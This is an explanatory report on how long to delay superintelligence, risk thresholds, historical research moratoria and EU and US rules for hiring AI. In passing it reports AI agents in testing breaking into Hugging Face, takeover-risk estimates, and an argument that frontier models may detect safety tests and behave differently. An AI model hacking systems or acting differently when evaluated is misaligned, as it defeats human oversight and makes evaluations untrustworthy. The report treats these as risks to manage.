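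Bostrom's full formula also counts the years people live before the launch and the small risk of death afterwards. With the same starting figures, it gives a wait of about 9.5 years. If people value years of life less the further off they are, at a discount rate of 3 percent, the wait lengthens to 11.6 years, because the distant centuries they would gain count for less while an early death is still nearly as bad. If life after success would also be twice as good as it is now, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner. Even an infinitely good future would justify waiting about 3.4 years, because people would still want better odds of reaching it.

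Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, and in a model that reflects this, the optimal wait is somewhat longer.

Bostrom's practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a version of his model in which the rate of safety progress changes. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. He assumes some weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. The best time to pause is usually once such a system exists, for between a few months and a few years. In some cases, speeding up beforehand is better because it brings the productive stage sooner.

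This advice assumes that the burst of safety progress will happen, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. It also assumes that a finished system is harmless until its developer deploys it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a system may already be dangerous during the pause meant to make it safe. The pause also has to be feasible. Bostrom notes that the leading companies are at most a few months ahead of one another, so a company that paused alone would soon lose its lead.

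Bostrom's last model comes closest to what advocates of precaution want. In it, the developer does not know whether the initial risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five levels in between, and runs repeated tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best policy is to launch soon after a run of passes and keep working after failures. This does better than any fixed launch date. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing to let the results change what they do.

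He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may dismiss the next call for one. Development may move to military programmes or less cooperative countries. Computing power may keep growing during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary halt may also become a permanent ban. For these reasons he declines to draw any particular policy from his models.

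### Whose lives and whose preferences

The most forceful reply, Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, objects first that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to cover this perspective too but left it out for length, and that he might never return to it.

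Häggström accuses him of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which he makes a bold claim but can retreat to a modest one when challenged. That seems too harsh, since the restriction to existing people is in the subtitle and the abstract. But the comparison with surgery does depend on that restriction, because a failed operation doesn't kill the patient's children. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people who care about their descendants can partly hedge against their own death by having children, but that extinction removes this hedge.

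Bostrom writes in a footnote to his paper that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would be a slight improvement on the present, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would approve of this, so average life expectancy cannot be the only measure of an acceptable risk, even for people who care only about those now alive.

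Häggström's second objection is that the models count years of healthy life instead of what people actually want. He guesses that an ordinary person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth a thousand-year life, would find the question crazy rather than answer 20 percent or even 1 percent. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, arguing that old people who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake roughly cancel out young people who want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. That is reasonable, but it leaves out the common wish that humanity should continue after everyone now alive has died.

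Even a weak wish of this kind makes a large difference. In the simplified example, people willing to give up a tenth of their own chance of reaching a successful launch to improve humanity's could wait about 19 years instead of 9. The risk at launch would fall from 20 percent to about 7, and humanity's chance of success would rise from 79 percent to 91.

Häggström's third objection is that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks it is reasonable to ask first for the approval of a solid majority of the world's population. But Bostrom shows that people who are old, sick or poor generally gain from an earlier launch, while the young and comfortable have less to lose by waiting, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. A healthy majority that votes to wait 20 years also imposes a risk on an 80-year-old who would rather gamble on an earlier launch. Delay therefore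 needs a justification too, even if the harm it does is much less likely to be total.

How much harm a delay does also depends on what people could achieve without superintelligence. A year's delay causes 62 million deaths only if superintelligence would have saved all of those people and nothing else could. Medical research would continue during a pause, with help from existing AI. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could make much longer waits worthwhile, and he calculates how long. His case for hurrying is therefore stronger the less likely such a treatment is, but he does not estimate that likelihood.

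### Economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of AI against higher incomes before he considers longer lives. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for every year that people use it, and asks when they should switch it off.

His answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Estimates for the United States put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. A 1 percent risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should start using the AI. As they grow richer, extra income matters less to them compared with staying alive. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly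 consumption.

How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. In that case, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction instead has an upper limit, as many economic models assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up by 57 percent and a total risk of about 4 percent. With a still stronger preference for safety, the total risk falls to about 2 percent. If the yearly danger is 2 percent instead of 1, it is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, and nobody should switch the AI on.

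In a second model, the whole risk comes at once. If satisfaction has an upper limit, the highest acceptable risk is about 5 percent for rapid growth and only 7 percent even for infinite income. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the highest acceptable risk rises to 29 percent. Extra years of life directly offset a risk of death, whereas extra money becomes less useful as people get richer. Bostrom's limits are high for the same reason. People who doubt that superintelligence would greatly extend life should therefore accept a risk of only a few percent, even if they expect it to make everyone rich.

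Jones also finds that the effect of giving more weight to future generations depends on what AI brings. If it brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, as Häggström would expect. If it brings longer lives, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. But in this model people must use the AI now or never. If they can wait, later generations could get the same long lives from a safer launch. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk any further, and that his calculations would apply only then. He also acknowledges that his models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people would disagree.

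In an interview with SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, Jones suggested that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If so, a risk limit that companies choose for themselves will probably be too high for most of the people it affects.

Giving priority to people alive today does not have to lead to haste, because spending money can reduce risk, as can taking more time. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, notes that the value usually placed on a life implies that people would each pay about $100,000, more than a year's income per person, to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing.

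### Risk limits in other industries

Other dangerous industries already use numerical limits. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and finds that government agencies there commonly decide how much risk is acceptable after weighing it against the benefits. Developers must then show that they meet the standard.

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, sets its safety goals relative to the risks people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the local risk of dying of cancer. In lecture slides, the nuclear engineer Kadak (2008) converts these into yearly probabilities of 5 in 10 million for early death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. The NRC calls these goals, not limits, so missing one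 does not automatically close a plant.

In aviation, a failure that could destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines such a failure as one that nobody expects to happen during the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. This corresponds to a probability of one in a billion per hour of flight.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives 1 percent existential risk per company per month as an example of a limit. The group supposes that going at full speed from AI that automates all programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. It guesses that regulation could reduce this risk to about 40 percent without letting China overtake the United States. Three companies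 each running a 1 percent risk per month would reach a combined risk of 40 percent in about 17 months.

| Source | Highest risk | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 97% | One launch that extends life expectancy to 1,400 years |
| Bostrom | 33% | One launch that adds 20 years of life |
| Jones | 29% | One-off risk, for rapid growth and doubled life expectancy |
| Jones | 5% | One-off risk, for rapid growth alone |
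| Aaronson | 2% | Continued AI development as a whole |
| AI Futures Project | 1% | One company for one month |
| Kadak, on the NRC's goal | 0.00005% | Early death of a resident near a reactor, in one year |
| AI Futures Project, on the FAA's limit | 0.0000001% | Catastrophic failure of an aircraft, in one hour of flight |

A risk of 1 percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 an hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation figure, and the accident would affect all of humanity instead of one aircraft. The AI Futures Project itself calls its threshold enormously high. It based the threshold on what the United States could achieve alone during a race with China, not on what the people at risk would accept. The figure is therefore better understood as an estimate of the least bad outcome available in a race than as a judgement that the risk is tolerable.

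Regulators could not simply copy the nuclear rule either, because a limit designed for separate accidents is too loose for a risk that everyone shares. One thousandth of the average person's 2.5 percent yearly chance of death is 1 in 40,000. For someone living near a reactor, that adds little to the dangers of ordinary life. For an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone, the same limit would allow 200,000 expected deaths a year and a yearly 1-in-40,000 chance of human extinction.

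The estimates also differ in quality. Engineers can test aircraft parts and count their failures, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. An AI limit would depend on the judgement of assessors, who might disagree by a factor of ten or more. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set the limit alone.

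### The price of meeting a limit

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to work out the losses that a limit like the AI Futures Project's would cause. In his model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below roughly 1 percent, and that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake.

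The promised risk ceiling and the promised deadline may conflict. At full speed, the most capable system in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to reduce the danger by that factor. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, this takes at least 17 months with all of the company's computing power, and the deadline allows 30 months for all work. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as that, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

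Gan proposes that the company first devote all its computing power to safety research, then follow its original development schedule, starting late. Because its supply of computing power will have grown in the meantime, it can keep to that schedule with a smaller share and use the rest to continue the safety work. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the total risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent if the company develops AI at full speed. Customers lose about 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, and they receive none in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of safety work at the start are enough, and customers lose only about 4 percent.

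On these figures, delay does little harm compared with the risk it removes. But Gan took the main figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and he stresses that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. He also leaves out the deaths that Bostrom counts. By Bostrom's measure, the average person loses a 2.5 percent chance of living to see a successful launch if it is delayed by a year. That is still far less than the 67 percentage points of risk that Gan's cautious plan removes. The 8 percent risk that remains under the plan would be four times what Aaronson was willing to accept.

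## What earlier halts to research achieved

Every plan for delay, including Gan's, depends on people holding back from work they are able to do. Oppenheimer's remark about technically sweet projects suggests they won't. Four cases test this. The leaders of his own project went ahead with the first nuclear explosion, but biologists held back, at least for a time, from recombinant DNA, heritable genome editing and mirror life.

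### The Trinity test

The fear that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere was mainly about nitrogen. If the explosion fused nitrogen nuclei in the air, the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction going. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton's view that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance.

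Emil Konopinski and two colleagues compared the energy that heated air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. If the losses were always larger, the reaction would die out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists assumed a very high rate and made the most dangerous assumption wherever else they were unsure. The losses still exceeded the gains, though the margin shrank at extreme temperatures that only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have produced.

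The written report dates from 1946, after the test, so the project's leaders did not override its closing call for more work when they went ahead in July 1945. A Physics Forums user, undefined314, quotes a 1991 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that Konopinski's work had "put the question really at rest". The leaders did secretly accept some remaining uncertainty on behalf of everyone alive, but they had a better argument for going ahead than the report's last sentence suggests.

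Nobody halted the Manhattan Project, so there was no delay that could cause harm. The original reason for hurrying was the fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany surrendered two months before the first test, but the project continued, as did the war with Japan.

Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that further research was needed. But the physicists could use known laws to estimate the worst that a bomb might do, while OpenAI had test results, which show what a model did under certain conditions rather than the most it could do.

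### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar rules

In 1973, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. They worried that a bacterium carrying, say, a toxin gene or part of a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments. The committee could not enforce this, but leading researchers complied. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the experiments.

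Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes four levels of containment and a group of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
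|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Also restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting animal virus genes, or unidentified fragments of mammal DNA, into bacteria | Also gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and host bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
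| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Also airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, and rigorously tested hosts that can grow only in the laboratory |
| Too dangerous for now | Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, or growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products | None considered adequate |

The weakened hosts were the most original part of the scheme. If the bacteria escaped the physical barriers, they would probably die, and the organisers expected this to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. But researchers had to test a weakened strain before relying on it.

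An experiment could move between levels as people learned more. For example, a random fragment of monkey DNA might contain a hidden virus, so researchers had to start in a moderate-risk laboratory. Once they had identified the fragment and found it harmless, they could continue under low-risk conditions. The organisers described all their risk ratings as interim, to be raised or lowered as evidence came in. They also asked for regular reassessment and for research on whether laboratory bacteria survive in nature, which biologists knew little about.

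In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into rules for the work it paid for. The rules set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and separate grades for the weakened hosts. The NIH began to relax them in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the hazards were smaller than feared. Within a few years most routine experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

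The general pause set research back only modestly. It lasted about seven months, although some experiments waited longer, and the field went on to produce insulin and many other medicines. No known epidemic came from the research, but the danger may never have been great, so this is not evidence that the rules prevented one. The episode does show that scientists can stop voluntarily and resume in stages, provided that they can learn from each stage before starting the next.

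Critics object that the scientists set the terms themselves. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that technical talks dominated the meeting and nobody discussed who would be affected. He said participants started on guidelines only after lawyers raised liability. The organisers' statement does cover the risk to the public, but only from laboratory accidents and later large-scale use. It leaves out weapons and the genetic alteration of people.

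Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon demanded a say. In 1976 the city council stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of local people studied the matter. The panel let the work resume with a few extra safeguards. Involving the public delayed the work but did not lead to a ban, so the Asilomar scientists might have shared the decision with little harm to their research.

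### Heritable genome editing

A change to an embryo, egg or sperm can pass to every later generation, unlike an edit to a patient's blood cells, which affects only that patient. As gene editing became cheap and precise, scientists feared that errors would become hereditary. UN News (2015) reported that UNESCO's bioethics committee also feared that changes to descendants would "renew eugenics".

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. *On Human Gene Editing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reproduces the organising committee's statement, which supported laboratory research on embryos but said that nobody should use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. According to LaBarbera, this restriction could be lifted only after researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was broad agreement in society. The committee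 did not say who would decide when society had agreed. It also had no way to punish anyone who went ahead, although many countries already had their own restrictions.

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent the father's HIV from infecting them. Several American scientists had known about the plan but not made it public, so others learned of it too late to intervene.

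The summit's organisers condemned the experiment. But the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) also said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials, a more permissive position than in 2015. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made such work a specific crime.

The norm survived the breach in that no wave of imitators followed, which may be partly because few people had much to gain. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, so the halt has done patients little harm so far. The norm could still weaken, since American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing by 2025.

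### Mirror life

All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" units. A mirror bacterium would have these molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They explained that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror microbe. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. The scientists could not rule out fatal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans.

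Some of them had wanted to build such an organism themselves. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). The synthetic biologist John Glass told Ornes that the workshop that recommended funding had included no immunologist or infectious disease specialist. Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher, later took his concerns to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted other experts, who could not reassure him. Chemists had briefly pointed out the danger in 1992, but the field had not followed it up.

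"Confronting risks of mirror life," published in Science, calls for the halt to last unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It would also bar anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. It would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make good drugs.

They do not think Asilomar's method would work here. A weakened mirror bacterium could escape through evolution or human error, and someone who had one could fairly easily engineer the weakness away. Biologists learned about recombinant DNA from small, contained experiments, but even the first mirror bacterium might be too dangerous to make. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argues for the same reason that prevention is the only reliable defence.

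In 2025 two of the Science authors wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life Addressing Potential Biothreat* that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Several funders have refused to support such research, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to report prohibited work can lose their federal funding for up to five years. But the policy does not forbid privately funded work, and banning that would require further legislation. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, there is no binding global ban.

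Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage". Others point out that immune systems already recognise some sugars in both forms. Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Kate Adamala, the lead author of the Science article, would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, which are reversed versions of the cell's protein factories. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules in China, wants to develop them because they could produce drugs more efficiently. The halt gives up little as long as it covers only whole organisms, but extending it to ribosomes might prevent the development of useful medicines.

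It is too early to call this halt a success, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in the two years since the warning. The scientists who issued it estimated that the ability was at least a decade away, but research that remains permitted is bringing it closer. The Straits Times reports that in 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota assembled a non-mirror synthetic cell that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. The halt will be tested when a laboratory can make a mirror organism cheaply and someone has a reason to do so.

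### Which conditions hold for advanced AI

| Case | Who could proceed | Physical bottleneck | Value of proceeding | Could outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | One government project | Uranium and plutonium | Very high, for military reasons | Yes, a nuclear explosion is hard to hide |
| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories, mostly with public funding | Weak | Scientific at first, commercial soon after | Rarely before publication |
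| Heritable editing | Many laboratories working with fertility clinics | Weak | Small for most patients | Often only after a birth |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Strong, since key technologies are missing | Small | Few early signs |
| Advanced AI | A few leading companies, with others months behind | Strong: advanced chips, data centres and electricity | Very high, both commercial and military | Large data centres, but not the work inside them |

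Four cases are too few to establish a law, but they suggest that valuable work is harder to halt, which is discouraging for AI. Biologists held back when the work had no immediate commercial use, or when patients had good alternatives. AI companies would be giving up a large and growing business, and governments a possible military advantage. Trinity is the case most like AI in this respect, and nobody stopped. AI companies did not stop either when an open letter in 2023 asked them to pause training their most powerful models for six months.

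The small number of leading AI companies makes agreement easier, though the number of actors grows when developers publish their models' weights. The NIH could enforce its rules on recombinant DNA by withholding grants, but AI companies rely mainly on private money, so restrictions on public funding would affect them much less. The American policy on mirror life has the same gap for privately funded research.

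The best reason for optimism is that training a frontier model takes a vast number of specialised chips, which come from very few factories. He Jiankui needed no rare materials, so governments could restrict these chips more easily than gene-editing tools. Proposals for an AI treaty often rely on this. Restricting chips will become less effective if better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer of them.

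Violations of a halt on AI research would be harder to detect. An inspector can find a large data centre but cannot tell from outside whether its computers are answering customers' questions or training a more dangerous model. Even OpenAI took more than a week to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. To check compliance, outsiders would need access to a company's records and staff, or reports from employees.

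A halt also works better if people can separate the forbidden work from the useful work. Biologists could permit embryo research but forbid using the embryos to start pregnancies, and they can study mirror proteins without making a mirror bacterium. AI has no equally clear line, because the skills that make a model a better programmer also make it better at breaking into computers and developing its successors.

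Asilomar's method of matching containment to risk could still work for models that developers can test safely. But AI has no equivalent of the weakened bacteria that die outside the laboratory, since a stolen copy of a model runs on any sufficiently powerful computers. The method also depends on trustworthy tests, and Häggström argues that frontier models are close to being able to recognise a safety test and behave differently during it, which bacteria cannot do.

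## Safeguards for AI in everyday use

Matching precautions to risk, as the biologists at Asilomar did, is easier for ordinary AI than for frontier models. A program that ranks job applicants doesn't behave differently when someone tests it, and an employer who finds a fault can stop using the program. Some governments already require safeguards for such programs, so there is some evidence of how well those safeguards work.

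Suppose a software company sells a program that scores job applicants' CVs, and a supermarket chain uses the scores to decide whom to interview. The program learned from past hiring decisions, and it marks down qualified women. Different safeguards could catch this fault during design, during use, or only when a rejected applicant goes to court.

### Sorting by risk under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. The EU amended it in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text. The Act sorts AI systems mainly by their intended use.

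| Tier | Examples | Main rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, inferring workers' emotions | Nobody may sell or use the system | In force since February 2025; bans on AI-made child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk | Recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking | Duties before release and during use | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts |
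| Disclosure duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| The rest | Spam filters, video games | Almost no duties beyond helping staff to understand AI | In force |

The CV program is high-risk because the Act lists software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. A listed tool can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format, but its developer must document why the exemption applies and register the tool. The CV program would not qualify, because scoring someone's suitability for a job is profiling, and a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

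Some hiring tools are illegal altogether. The European Commission interprets the ban on inferring emotions at work as covering recruitment, so the company could not add a feature that judged applicants' enthusiasm from their faces.

Most of the duties that would protect the supermarket's applicants do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date is fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

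The postponement formally covers only the classification of high-risk systems and the main duties attached to it. The rules on self-assessment, incident reports and explanations appear elsewhere in the Act, and their general start date has passed. But they concern high-risk systems, and no hiring tool counts as one until December 2027, so these duties probably have to wait too.

A program on the market before the new deadline will be exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems are not exempt and must comply by August 2030. For everyone else, the exemption rewards a company for releasing its program early and then leaving the design alone, which is a strange incentive for a safety law. A company that keeps improving its product will probably lose the exemption before long.

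### What the developer must do before release

Once the high-risk duties apply, the developer will have to start with risk management. It must list the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from likely misuse, and reduce them as far as technically feasible. For the CV program, the list might include past decisions that favoured men, career gaps that lower parents' scores, and unusual CV layouts that the software misreads.

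The developer chooses measures and thresholds in advance, then tests the program against them. The Act requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", and in practice the developer makes that judgement. Unlike the rules for aircraft and nuclear plants, the Act sets no numerical limit on that risk.

The data for training and testing must also be relevant, representative enough and as free of errors as possible, and the developer must look for biases and correct them. A hiring tool can still be biased after each applicant's sex is deleted from the records, because other words in a CV can indicate it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes a tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

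A developer has to know applicants' ethnicity to find ethnic bias, but EU law gives this data special protection. The Act lets developers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial data, would not work, and they must delete it afterwards. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the July amendments extended this permission to organisations that use AI systems. The supermarket could therefore run its own test instead of relying on the developer's.

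The developer must also write a technical file that describes the program's purpose, design, data and tests, and keep it for ten years. The supermarket gets instructions that state how accurate the program is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

The last step is conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. For hiring tools, the developer does this check itself. It reviews its file, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the program in an EU database. The Act places the burden of proof on the developer, as the strong form of precaution demands, but no outsider has to examine the proof before release. National authorities can ask for the documents and data later, and for the source code if those are not enough. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to hiring tools if self-assessment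 works badly.

The Act exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market. The exemption is reasonable for the CV program, which cannot reject anyone until an employer uses it. The Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable models. Without those duties, the exemption would leave a serious gap, because advanced AI can cause harm during testing, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in.

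### The voluntary route in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Its best-known general guide is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in January 2023.

The framework divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", the developer of the CV program would decide who is responsible for its risks and who can stop a release. Under "map", it would describe where employers will use the program and whom it might harm. Under "measure", it would measure accuracy and bias. Under "manage", it would use the results to decide which risks to fix, which to accept, and when to switch the program off.

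NIST's guidance is similar to the risk management that the EU Act requires. It even advises organisations to stop development safely if a system presents unacceptable risks, until those risks can be managed. But each organisation decides which risks are unacceptable, and nobody checks the decision. The guidance also gives a rejected applicant no notice, explanation or right to complain.

Because the framework is voluntary, NIST can revise it without new legislation, and a small company can start with the parts that matter most for its product. But careless companies have the least reason to adopt it. Lawmakers can give them a reason, as Texas did with a law that took effect in January 2026. Under that law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's guidance or a similar framework. It is hard to tell whether the framework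 reduces harm, partly because companies do not have to report whether they use it.

### Duties while the program is in use

The Act's other safeguards for high-risk systems take effect once the supermarket starts ranking applicants.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | Who acts | What the applicant gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Use of the system in decisions about people | Employer | Notice that the system is in use |
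| Explanation | A decision based on the system's output that significantly harms the person | Employer | An account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Human oversight | Any use | Developer builds the controls, employer assigns competent staff | A chance that someone corrects a wrong score |
| Logging | Any use | Developer and employer keep the records they control for at least six months | Evidence, if an authority or court obtains it |
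| Incident report | A probable link between the system and serious harm, including a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | Developer, usually within 15 days | Nothing directly |
| Suspension or withdrawal | Signs that the system endangers health, safety or rights | Employer suspends use, authority can order correction or withdrawal | Protection from further errors |
| Complaint | Grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | Anyone may complain to the authority | The authority takes the complaint into account |

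The disclosure duties already in force would not help much here. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and that breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. But applicants never interact with the CV program, so someone it rejects in December 2026 may never find out through the AI Act that software ranked her application. EU data protection law gives people some rights when software alone makes an important decision, but an employer may argue that a recruiter made the decision.

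An explanation is useful only if it is specific. If the applicant is told "a two-year career gap lowered your score", she has something to challenge, but "the system assessed your experience" tells her almost nothing. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying what AI agents claim, similarly argues that applicants and auditors need recorded evidence of what the system concluded about each candidate and from which source. The Act requires logs that make a system's operation traceable, but it does not prescribe that much detail for hiring tools.

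Suppose the supermarket compares its interview lists after a few months and discovers the bias against women. If it regards this as a serious incident, it must immediately tell the developer and then the authorities. It must also stop using the program if further use would endanger applicants' rights. The developer has to investigate and report. If the authorities find that the program breaks the rules, they can give the developer up to 15 working days to correct it, and can withdraw it from the market if the developer does not comply.

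This could protect later applicants fairly quickly, but only if somebody compares the outcomes, because each rejection looks unremarkable on its own. None of these steps requires the supermarket to contact the women it has already turned down.

### Whether human reviewers catch errors

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They should also know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

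In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from the available research that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and software companies avoid blame for faulty tools. He proposed requiring agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that the planned oversight works.

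People can adopt an AI system's bias when they use its recommendations in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured candidates of one race, participants chose those candidates up to 90 percent of the time. The participants had no real vacancy to fill, so professional recruiters with something at stake might be more careful.

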